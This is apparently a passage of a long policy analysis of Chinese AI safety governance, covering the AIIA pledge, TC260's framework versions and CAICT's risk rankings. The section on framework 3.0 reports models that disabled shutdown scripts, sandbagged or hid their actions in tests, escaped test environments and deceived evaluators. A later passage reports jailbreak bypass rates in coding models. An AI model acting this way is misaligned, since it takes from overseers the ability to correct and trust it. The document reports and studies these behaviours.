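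The Bletchley summit probably made it easier for company leaders to talk about risk, but didn't give them a reason to. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing that March, which is a better clue to motive because it shows he already belonged to the circle discussing these ideas. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, had worked at Google and Microsoft and had already called for minimum spending on safety. Both men had foreign contacts, which fits the common-cause explanation.

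The signatures of MiniMax and 01.AI in February 2025 are much weaker evidence for any explanation, because several things could have persuaded the companies to sign and the dates are too close together to tell which did. The plenum had already issued its decision, and both companies had signed the domestic pledge six weeks earlier. On 21 January Ding Xuexiang, one of China's top seven leaders, had warned at Davos against reckless international competition in AI. The Paris summit was days away. The two companies could also see that Zhipu had a place on the domestic pledge, which suggests that officials had not held its Seoul signature against it.

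### A Chinese institute built for foreign partners

The summits' influence is clearest in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which has no companies among its known founders. At Bletchley, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that were to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to these institutes, debuted at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025.

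*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the institute's origins through dozens of interviews. The British and American institutes gave a group of well-connected Chinese experts a model and a reason to want a counterpart. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role during 2024, and some put up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. The institute was eventually set up as a network, so the government did not have to choose among them.

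Concordia AI lists eight founding members:

- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and Tsinghua University
- three state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks under the industry ministry: CAICT, which helped to launch the domestic pledge, and CCID, which works on industrial development and has little record in AI safety

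Tsinghua is the centre of the network, which uses the university's address and telephone number. People who speak for the network include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by the same three researchers, reports that an official of the state planning agency publicly confirmed this, and that CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The British institute had more than 100 staff and about £50 million a year. CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in talks with foreign institutes. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do. It also took up the companies' domestic pledge at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025.

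Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to secure a place in international discussions, while several of CnAISDA's leading figures are sincerely worried about catastrophe. It changed little for companies at first, because it could not require them to test anything.

### What reached a Chinese audience

CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. The document it presented in Paris also differs by language, as the two versions reprinted by Singer and colleagues show. The English version calls for scientists and governments to agree on "thresholds" for early warning about systems whose risks could be catastrophic or existential. The Chinese version calls only for early warning (预警) about such systems. It keeps "catastrophic or existential", so the fear was not hidden from Chinese readers, but it omits "thresholds",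 which implies a fixed point at which somebody has to act.

The companies' domestic pledge differs from the Seoul commitments in the same way, which makes it less likely that the single word was an accident of translation. The pledge makes similar promises on testing and transparency but sets no thresholds for intolerable risk. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to reassure technology companies after its earlier crackdown on them.

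Executives had less to repeat. For the British announcement in Seoul, Zhang Peng provided a statement in English that called AI safety a "crucial responsibility" and mentioned aligning AI systems with human values. He named no harm, so the statement fits none of the four levels, even though the document his company had signed was about severe risks. The nearest Chinese equivalent from Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI is the domestic pledge they signed, which is a collective text rather than a leader's own words.

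The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Zhipu rarely discusses catastrophic risk in its corporate communications, although its leaders had begun to engage with the subject. It also found that Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss catastrophic risk in public. The institute may have missed speeches in Chinese. Andrew Yao, who as a professor has more leeway than company leaders, signed international warnings and then spoke just as bluntly in China, saying in Shanghai in July 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

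## The July 2024 Third Plenum decision and the companies' safety pledge

The Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum from 15 to 18 July 2024, the same month as Yao's warning in Shanghai. A third plenum takes place about once every five years and sets the country's domestic agenda. This one produced a 50-page decision with 300 reform measures that officials are to complete by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. One measure, half a sentence long, is about AI safety. No higher-ranking text mentioned the subject between 2023 and 2025. Five months after the plenum, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a joint safety pledge, but there is little public evidence that the measure led to it.

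### Half a sentence on public safety

In the official English text of the decision, the Party promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese (建立人工智能安全监管制度) is closer to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", as Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*. In the first half of the same sentence, the Party promises to strengthen cybersecurity.

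The clause is part of item 51, on public security governance, in the chapter on national security. Item 51 starts with emergency response and disaster relief, followed by workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biosafety, and then cybersecurity and AI. The decision covers generative AI in a separate measure, which BNN Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) lists right after the reform of internet management, where content control would belong. Sheehan is therefore confident that the clause is not about what chatbots say. He thinks the Party meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics.

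This argument is good on what the clause excludes but weaker on what it covers, because item 51 is a mixed list, and an official at the CAC could easily read the AI clause as an extension of the cybersecurity promise in the same sentence. The English wording doesn't settle what the clause covers either. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) notes that the official translation uses "safety" where translations of some earlier documents used "security", but BNN Bloomberg's summary has "AI security supervision system". A Chinese executive would have seen only *anquan*, which can mean either, and would have had to infer the meaning from context.

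The Party also issued a study guide, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, for people who had to carry out the decision. Study Press and Party Building Books Publishing Press published it. One belongs to the Party's Propaganda Department and the other to its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. Ng says Xi and other top leaders co-edited the official study materials, but CSIS, which translated parts of this guide, credits teams at the two publishers. Ng and CSIS may be describing different books.

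Question 97 of the guide is why China needs a regulatory system for AI safety. The answer has three parts:

- AI is developing quickly and could change employment, strain law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations.
- China must not repeat the mistake of developing first and governing later, and must give up growth "at the expense of safety".
- Other countries are already acting. The guide mentions American standards, European rules and Britain's AI summit, and wants China to take part in global governance and to lead it.

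The guide does not mention loss of control or weapons. It does warn of "unpredictable security risks" and repeats the old phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable", but an executive who wanted official support for talking about human extinction would have found little to quote. The Party also cited the Bletchley summit when it explained its own clause. This matters more for choosing between the explanations, because it is what we would expect if foreign events were influencing officials as well as companies. However, officials can also cite a summit to justify something they had already decided to do.

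An opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to the discussion of AI safety abroad. Sheehan reports that it called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models controllable. He describes the follow-up texts as mixed.

### How much the leadership's view had changed

In Colville's interview *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), Sheehan said that no policy document at this level had previously referred directly to AI safety in the sense of public safety. In his account, the leadership treated AI regulation until mid-2023 as a matter of managing public opinion, which it could leave to the CAC. After that, the Politburo and the Central Committee wanted to be more directly involved because they had come to see AI as a question of national power. Meanwhile, elite scientists had begun to warn about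 catastrophe, and Sheehan believes the plenum clause is one of the strongest signs that the leadership was listening to them.

When asked what the leaders themselves understand about AI, he answered that "we don't really know". There is only circumstantial evidence that worried scientists wrote or inspired the clause. Xi sent Andrew Yao a personal letter of congratulation. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper which argued that a self-improving AI would end in catastrophe unless people took countermeasures. These connections show only that worried scientists had access to top leaders.

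The text names no agency and no mechanism. This is normal for a plenum decision, since under item 60 departments and regions are to set the tasks and timelines afterwards and designate who is responsible for each reform. The China Media Project notes that commentators found few specifics in the decision as a whole. Sheehan called the form of the future system "up for debate" and thought it unclear which risks the Party meant. Companies had no new procedure to follow and no official to consult, so in the short run the clause could affect what they said only by changing the political atmosphere.

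### What officials have built since

Most of the follow-up consists of plans and standards, including TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024. The Shanghai and Beijing city governments set up AI safety laboratories in July and September, although Concordia AI had heard nothing further about the Shanghai one by early 2025. In January 2025 TC260 released a draft map of 24 current and future standards. It includes a proposed guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, though Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on it. The industry ministry, MIIT, created its own AI standards committee in December 2024, with a working group on safety. The committee's draft plan of March 2025 allowed two to three years to finish its standards.

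Officials also kept AI in the category where the plenum had put it. The revised National Emergency Response Plan of 25 February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, next to animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later, a Politburo study session on building a safer China again grouped AI with disaster prevention and with food and drug safety. These later groupings are good evidence for Sheehan's reading, because they make it unlikely that the drafters placed the clause there by accident.

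Some security experts read the clause broadly. In December 2024 the head of an office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security authorities, published an essay, summarised by Concordia AI, predicting that AI safety will be a "key area of work for the next five years" because the plenum decision included it. The essay recommends preventing misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, but it also counts developing more slowly than other countries as a risk. It does not explicitly mention loss of control.

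The supervision system is harder to find. In January 2025, Zhang and Li of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences were still proposing what it should consist of. *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025) calls for the state to lead, with markets and communities in supporting roles. Two months later, the legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. In April 2025, Xi called for faster lawmaking and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to a translation by CSET (2025). MIRI quotes him calling for much the same systems in July 2026. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), by the industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, states that traditional management mechanisms fit AI poorly and that industry urgently needs a systematic framework.

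The Party has a heading for AI safety, several lists of standards and a line in the emergency plan. But by mid-2026 there was little public sign that any regulator had the job of stopping a model because of what it can do. The deadline is 2029, so it is too early to call this a failure.

### Six promises and seventeen signatures

The clearest corporate act after the plenum came on 24 December 2024, when the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) announced that 17 companies had endorsed its safety commitments. The alliance is an industry body under the guidance of MIIT. In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the companies promise to:

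1. put a leader in charge of AI safety, set up a specialist team, define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risks throughout a model's life, with suitable measures for open-source releases
2. test models before each release or update, with expert red-teaming, and give priority for large models to reasoning, decision-making and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law
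3. protect training data against poisoning (deliberate contamination), encrypt operational data and guard users' privacy
4. secure the software and hardware on which models run, with regular penetration tests and a plan for incidents
5. disclose their safety measures and tell the public what a model can do, where its limits are and what risks it carries
6. research frontier safety, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in embodied AI such as robots, and share the results

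The English list of signatories uses registered company names, some of them in literal translation, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything". Under their usual names they are:

| Type of company | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Internet platforms and affiliates | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance (through its subsidiary Volcano Engine) |
| Start-ups that build large models | DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
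| Older AI specialists | iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm |
| Telecoms and equipment | Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary |
| Cybersecurity | 360 |

Concordia AI calls the pledge the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. Baichuan, Moonshot AI and ModelBest were not among the first signatories, although their chief executives had all spoken about AI safety at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Baichuan's chief executive had compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. Those remarks came a month before the plenum, so the decision cannot have prompted them. They also show that whether a company signed is a poor guide to how openly its leader talks about AI safety.

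The pledge isn't enforced, but CAICT, a think tank under a Chinese ministry, did follow up on it. It asked the signatories to send details of their implementation by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety tests, so that it could compile good practice for the industry. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as models. These describe which dangerous capabilities the two American companies look for and what they will do if they find them. The pledge doesn't require signatories to have a policy of this kind.

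### What the pledge leaves out of the Seoul text

The "baseline" in the first promise is the closest thing in the pledge to the thresholds of the Seoul commitments, but the companies do not say how severe a risk must be to cross it, and they do not commit to any particular action if a model crosses it. A signatory could define a baseline, find that a model exceeds it, record its "mitigation" measures and release the model without breaking the pledge. It has to publish its "safety and security governance measures", but not the baseline.

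The Chinese pledge is broader in some other respects. Its second promise covers AI models in general, not only the most advanced ones, and applies to every update as well as every release. Singer adds that the Chinese text has more on data, infrastructure and open-source models, which are a strength of Chinese developers. These protections are useful, but most would be equally useful for ordinary software, such as a payments app.

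### Convergence with foreign safety thinking, or the Party's own meaning of *anquan*

Singer sees the pledge as part of a "surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and Western developers on the need for safeguards. His main evidence is that the pledge and the Seoul commitments both promise red-teaming, transparency and dedicated safety organisation, sometimes in identical words. He concludes that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese pledge. Both documents also promise to use AI to solve the world's great problems. That is an odd promise for a safety pledge, and its appearance in both is hard to explain except by copying.

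Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied in the summer of 2025 that people were using the same words to mean different things. He points out that 10 of the 17 signatories had input into the CAC's safety standards, which emphasise political content. A key body in the drafting also helped write a set of sample test questions that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville then asked chatbots in English for exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave no programmes and praised the government's efforts, while Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government initiatives. He infers that the companies understand "safety and security" in the pledge as a Party-led project that puts political security first.

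The wording fully supports neither of them. The English text of the pledge does not contain the words "catastrophic" or "severe" and mentions no weapons. Singer describes the red-teaming as a search for severe threats, but the companies promise to prioritize ordinary commercial domains such as finance and education. Only the phrase "uncontrollable elements" comes close to the fear of losing control, and it appears alongside bias and discrimination in the sixth promise, which is a promise to do research.

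Colville's political reading does badly on the same test. The pledge doesn't mention socialist values, national unity, social stability or forbidden content. Two of its six promises, on data and on infrastructure, concern ordinary information security. His evidence convincingly shows what the law requires of companies, but those requirements applied before they signed the pledge. If *anquan* in the pledge meant only meeting those requirements, the companies were volunteering to obey existing rules. This is possible, and it would help explain why so many of them signed.

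The alliance's own testing at the time is a better clue to the meaning. In April 2024, AIIA and CAICT launched an AI safety benchmark covering ethics, data security and content security. Concordia AI describes it as mostly about ordinary content concerns, with a few questions on hazardous chemicals and on whether a model has hostile inclinations towards humanity. Late in the year, the two bodies also held workshops on AI agents, where one topic was cyberattacks by agents. CAICT reports from September and December 2024 discussed weapons misuse and loss of control. The people behind the pledge clearly knew about catastrophic risk and took some interest in it, but they gave it only a small share of their tests and almost none of the pledge.

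Singer therefore explains the text's origins better, while Colville is more useful on what a company has to do to stay in business. The pledge is weak evidence of what its signatories fear, because a company could sign it without naming any large-scale harm. On the scale of corporate speech, it is mainly compliance wording, with one phrase that leans towards loss of control.

### From the plenum to the companies

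If the plenum caused the pledge, its influence should have passed from the Central Committee to MIIT, then to CAICT, the alliance (AIIA) and finally the companies. The later steps are well documented. CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which announced a revised pledge, identifies Yu Xiaohui as both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, and CAICT as the alliance's secretariat, so for practical purposes the two are one organisation here. The list of signatories and CAICT's request for details document the last step, although it is not public who approached the companies or how freely they could refuse.

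CAICT is also known to be under MIIT, but there is no record of the ministry instructing anyone to write a pledge, and Singer speaks only of "implicit backing". He does have a precedent for taking such backing seriously. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the alliance, led by CAICT officials, made recommendations and drew up an earlier self-discipline pledge, which he says laid the foundation for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In that case the industry document came before the regulation, whereas the companies' safety pledge came after the plenum decision.

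The first step is the weakest, because the decision gives MIIT no role in AI safety and the pledge does not mention the decision. The companies promise to use "high-level safety and security measures to support high-quality development", which resembles a line at the start of the decision's national security chapter about development and security reinforcing each other. But this is a stock formula that anyone writing for a ministry could have used without thinking of the plenum. The pledge's other official phrases, "people-centered" and "AI for good", match Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The preface to CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), published the same month as the pledge, also invokes the Initiative and says that the report draws on international experience.

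The plenum may still have mattered indirectly. Between the Seoul summit, where the big platforms signed nothing, and December, the Party had declared AI safety a national task. That would have made it easier for CAICT to propose a pledge and riskier for a big platform to decline. A simpler explanation, which does not depend on the plenum, is also plausible. CAICT may have read the Seoul text, written a milder Chinese version and offered it to companies that preferred a domestic sponsor.

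Leaders' statements about the pledge would help to decide this, but there are hardly any. Neither Singer nor Colville quotes a signatory's chief executive on it, and neither does Concordia AI's review of what company leaders said in 2024, though the review appeared only weeks after the signing. Other remarks from signatory companies after the plenum were cautious. Zhou Hongyi of 360 acknowledged in August 2024 that nobody could eliminate hallucinations, a model's confident errors, from AI in its current form. An Ant Group executive at that year's World Internet Conference proposed a traffic-light system, with red for applications that violate human values. Zhou was describing a technical flaw, and the Ant executive didn't link the red light to a specific danger.

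The contrast with Seoul fits poorly with the permission explanation. Within weeks of Seoul, and before the plenum met, Zhipu's Zhang Peng told a Beijing audience that his company had signed the foreign pledge. The domestic pledge had official sponsors and far more signatories, which should have made it the safer subject. Its most visible spokesman, however, has been Yu Xiaohui, who runs a think tank for the ministry and presented the revised version in Shanghai in July 2025.

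## The AI Safety Governance Framework and its use by companies

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September, less than two months after the Third Plenum promised a system for AI safety. The framework lists risks that such a system might cover, including a future AI that tries to "seize control from humans" and models that help amateurs design biological weapons. The committee released a second version in September 2025 and a third in September 2026. Executives who wanted to raise catastrophic risks could now cite official language, so any effect of official signals on what companies say should be relatively easy to see here.

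### A catalogue without legal force

TC260's framework describes each risk, matches it with technical countermeasures and policy measures, and adds safety guidelines for people who build and use AI. The CAC guides the work and launches each version at its annual cybersecurity week.

Companies can ignore the Framework without breaking the law. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it to the voluntary AI risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls the third version a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing companies. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*,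 the CAC has not rushed to write more binding law since its rules on generative AI, and maintains its influence through annual updates to the Framework.

TC260's intended audience is less clear. It published the first two versions with official English translations and presented the Framework as a way to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Sheehan and Singer still think the main audience is domestic. The CAC launched version 2.0 in China, a week before the UN meetings where China presented a different initiative, and version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. If they are right, the Framework gives a chief executive better political cover in China for discussing AI risk than Xi's Initiative does.

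The Framework's list of risks is broad, and parts of it have little to do with what foreign researchers call AI safety. In version 1.0, TC260 lists foreign export restrictions on chips and software as a safety risk and expresses concern about "ideological security". A company that says it follows the Framework could therefore mean several different things.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

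Sheehan and Singer describe most of the changes in version 2.0, and China Daily (2025) adds the new principle on loss of control.

| Theme | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The last of the ethical risks, placed "in the future" | A governance principle, and the first item in a new appendix on trustworthy AI |
| Weapons | AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Extremists could also get such knowledge when a model looks up outside documents |
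| Open models | Flaws in a base model can pass to the models built on it | Criminals could also use open models to train "malicious models" |
| Social effects | New views of employment, fertility and education may challenge the "traditional social order" | Demand for traditional labour falls sharply, people learn less independently, and some depend on AI emotionally |

In version 2.0, TC260 improved its descriptions of the dangers more than its remedies. It repeated its advice from version 1.0 that developers keep sensitive data about these weapons out of their training sets. But filtering the training data does little against the new danger in the table, because a model that searches documents while it answers can find information missing from its training data.

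Version 1.0 treated open-source release mainly as a benefit, because it makes China's supply of AI technology more secure. Version 2.0 also discusses the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Sheehan and Singer call this passage the first authoritative Chinese discussion of those risks, but they find its remedy unsatisfying, a line saying that the assessment of how flaws spread "should be strengthened".

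TC260 only hinted at job losses in 2024, but a year later it wrote with surprising frankness that AI reduces the value of labour in production. This gave executives some official backing to discuss AI's effect on work, which may be a more sensitive subject in China than rogue AI.

These changes have plausible causes outside Chinese politics. Sheehan and Singer connect them to the spread of open models and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. An expert named Hong told China Daily that version 2.0 brought China closer to international norms. Both accounts fit the common-cause explanation.

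### Loss of control in three versions

In version 1.0, TC260 lists the risk that an AI could acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. This is the last risk listed, after discrimination and changes to the social order. A table at the end gives one technical countermeasure for it, emergency controls for AI in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. TC260 tells organisations that use AI in those sectors to keep it under human control. The guidelines for developers do not include this instruction. The closest advice there is to find reliable alignment methods for "value and ethical risks".

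Version 1.0 also uses "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense, as one of the things that can go wrong when AI in finance, energy or transport is used improperly or attacked. An example is a self-driving car that malfunctions. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese writing of the term as applied to AI. In general usage, it can mean that something no longer follows its rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer manage it. An executive who uses the word 失控 may therefore be referring to a malfunction, such as a faulty robot.

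Version 2.0 of the framework is clearer about the risk of people losing control of AI. Its appendix calls for human control at critical stages so that people make the final decision, and its countermeasures include "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates because it brought existential risk into policy. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory argued in a commentary on the Cyberspace Administration of China's website that the aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, with humanity's long-term survival among the things to protect.

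By September 2026, TC260 was describing behaviour that developers had already seen. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with a warning about AI that improves itself recursively, with each improvement helping to produce the next. The committee writes that people may be unable to foresee or control the speed and direction of this process. It also wants research on catastrophic-risk norms that countries could agree on.

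The part on model safety has an entry for behaviour that departs from expectations. To finish a task, a model may take system permissions without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive the people who evaluate it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 then summarises cases from industry reports, without naming the developers:

- Some models kept working after an instruction to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
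- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

These cases are in the same part of the catalogue as hallucination. This probably makes the subject easier for companies to raise, because an engineer can report that a model ignored a shutdown command without predicting human extinction. TC260 had already included deception in TC260-003 in February 2024, but then left it off the list of risks in version 1.0.

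The wording of 3.0 shows that TC260 both follows and sends signals. Its fifth principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". This is almost word for word what Xi Jinping said in Shanghai in July 2026, as quoted by MIRI. But TC260 had made preventing loss of control a principle ten months before that speech, and Xi had called for similar monitoring and warning systems in April 2025. The committee and the leadership seem to have adopted each other's language over several years, so it is hard to pick a single date when the subject became safe to discuss.

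### The companies that helped to write it

According to Sheehan and Singer, the acknowledgements of version 2.0 list Alibaba and Huawei alongside research laboratories, universities and technical bodies close to the government. Other accounts are less specific about companies. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, mentions "leading enterprises", and Geopolitechs reports that TC260 gathered input for version 1.0 from across the AI community. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two state bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre of the CAC, but refers to companies only as "industry enterprises" (行业企业).

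An acknowledgement doesn't show who wrote which sentence. If the companies did shape the text, the passage on open models is a plausible example, because Alibaba publishes open models and the mild remedy in version 2.0 would demand little of it. But the government has generally supported open models too, so officials could have chosen that remedy on their own. Alibaba does have staff who write about AI policy, and it wrote a draft paper on China's approach to global AI governance, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, with an institute at Tsinghua University.

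Alibaba and Huawei helped write the Framework, so for them it was only partly a signal from the government. Some of their employees were probably discussing the risks with officials before version 2.0 came out. If either company later repeats the Framework's language, that is weak evidence that the Framework changed anything. Their involvement does suggest that specialists could discuss catastrophic risk with CAC staff without trouble, at least in a drafting group, but it doesn't show much about what a founder would feel free to say in public.

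### Citing it, adopting its categories and publishing tests

A company can cite the Framework with almost no effort. Organising its own risk policy around TC260's categories takes more work, and publishing a test result for one of the listed risks can embarrass the company.

The closest known thing to a company citing the Framework is a November 2025 article by Vincent Chow, listed in AI Safety in China, about researchers at DeepSeek and Alibaba who endorsed China's "misunderstood" AI regulatory framework. Judging by its title, the article could be about Chinese AI rules as a whole rather than this Framework. The endorsements also came from researchers, who have more leeway than chief executives.

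Neither Sheehan and Singer nor Geopolitechs gives an example of a company policy or model report built on the Framework. Such documents may still exist, since both were describing version 2.0 within about a month of its release. A fair search would check Chinese-language usage policies, model documentation, white papers and speeches for the Framework's title or distinctive categories, rather than for phrases like "safe and controllable", which companies were already using before 2024.

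Even a thorough search could miss companies that follow the Framework closely. In version 1.0, TC260 asks developers to test their models regularly and write detailed reports, but it doesn't ask them to publish the reports. It also asks service providers to report safety incidents to the authorities. A company could do all this without creating a public record.

The Framework's categories have spread mainly through standards. SESEC, a project that posts a European standardisation expert to China, expected new Chinese standards to follow version 1.0 largely in its basic elements. It was partly right, as TC260 has since completed the standards for labelling AI-generated content that version 1.0 had called for, but TC260's 2025 standard for filing leaves out the long-term risks. TC260 first put into standards the testable part of its catalogue, which was also the part closest to existing content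 rules.

The next standard, on grading AI risks, could affect companies more. Version 2.0 grades risks by how a system is used, how intelligent it is and how many people use it. SESEC lists five grades, from low to "extremely serious". Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for this grading. Once the standard is in use, companies may have to grade their products on TC260's scale even if their leaders never mention the Framework. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that the new guidelines follow the stages of a system's life, which should make them easier to turn into company procedures.

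The companies' safety pledge of December 2024 may also draw on the framework, though less directly. Three months earlier, TC260 had recommended that industry associations write self-regulation conventions "that exceed regulatory requirements". The pledge fits this description, and its promises on data and infrastructure overlap with TC260's catalogue. The recommendation may have contributed to the pledge, but its text was much more likely modelled on the Seoul commitments.

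Public test results mostly come from outside the companies. In November 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used advanced methods to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. These results are relevant to the Framework, which includes abuse for cyberattacks among its risks, but they don't show that the three developers had adopted TC260's categories. CAICT has also studied AI risk under its own schemes for years.

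The tests that Zhipu reported to the Future of Life Institute in 2025 are a similar case, because four of the five risk areas came from the institute's form.

Companies took more visible safety measures in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber-offence in the Kimi models. It reported the staged release on 10 September, four days before version 3.0 of the framework came out, so the new version's publication cannot have prompted it.

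Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that the new system combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said tests were most urgently lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. These tests would be useful, but none of them directly measures whether a model resists shutdown or deceives its evaluators, although TC260 had just described both problems.

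### CAICT's low ranking of loss of control

Official advisers did not all treat loss of control as urgent. On 24 November 2025, two months after TC260 had made it a governing principle, CAICT published a 58-page report that ranks AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. AI Safety in China summarises the ranking:

| Priority | Type of risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe and likely harms that current systems already cause | No specific examples |
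| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely and technically mature |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very severe, but unlikely in the near term and technically immature |
| Low | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage, among others | Limited or no real-world threat so far |

CAICT thus gives a chatbot that leaks information priority over an AI that escapes human control. This is a reasonable way to divide a regulator's time in a given year, but it works less well for irreversible harms, since waiting until they become likely may leave too little time to prepare. CAICT partly accepts this, because it also recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Its estimate of likelihood may also have become outdated. Ten months later, TC260 reported models that disabled their shutdown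 scripts, though such models are still far from the general intelligence that CAICT had in mind.

The ranking carries some official weight. According to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the report's four authors come from CAICT, the AI Industry Alliance and the ministries of industry and public security. An executive who read the report would have learned that loss of control was a legitimate subject but not a pressing one. Leaders who said nothing about it in late 2025 were therefore acting consistently with official advice, and one who warned of it loudly would have gone further than these experts.

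Other advisers went much further that month. At the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, a report by about 40 Chinese and foreign experts proposed international emergency procedures for catastrophic risks, including halting dangerous experiments and model deployment. *AI Safety in China* notes that the official readouts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mention AI and don't address its safety. It also describes an essay by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who wants the State Council to have the power to suspend AI development in extreme cases. Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

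Meanwhile, CAICT's own tests had become narrower. Its April 2024 benchmark had touched on power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but ChinAI found that the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination. CAICT later included hallucination results for 15 models in its report, and all of them made things up more than 10% of the time. CAICT observes that foreign tests tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

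## DeepSeek's rise and Xi's February 2025 meeting with private entrepreneurs

Xi Jinping met a group of private entrepreneurs in Beijing on 17 February 2025, a week after the Paris summit opened. The group included Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou developer whose R1 model had made it world-famous the month before. The meeting was about how the Party would treat private business, not about AI, so it could affect what founders said about AI risk only indirectly, by making them feel safer or more exposed. DeepSeek is a useful case because the state's interest in it grew very quickly and its staff have made so few public remarks that each one is important evidence.

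### From R1 to the meeting with Xi

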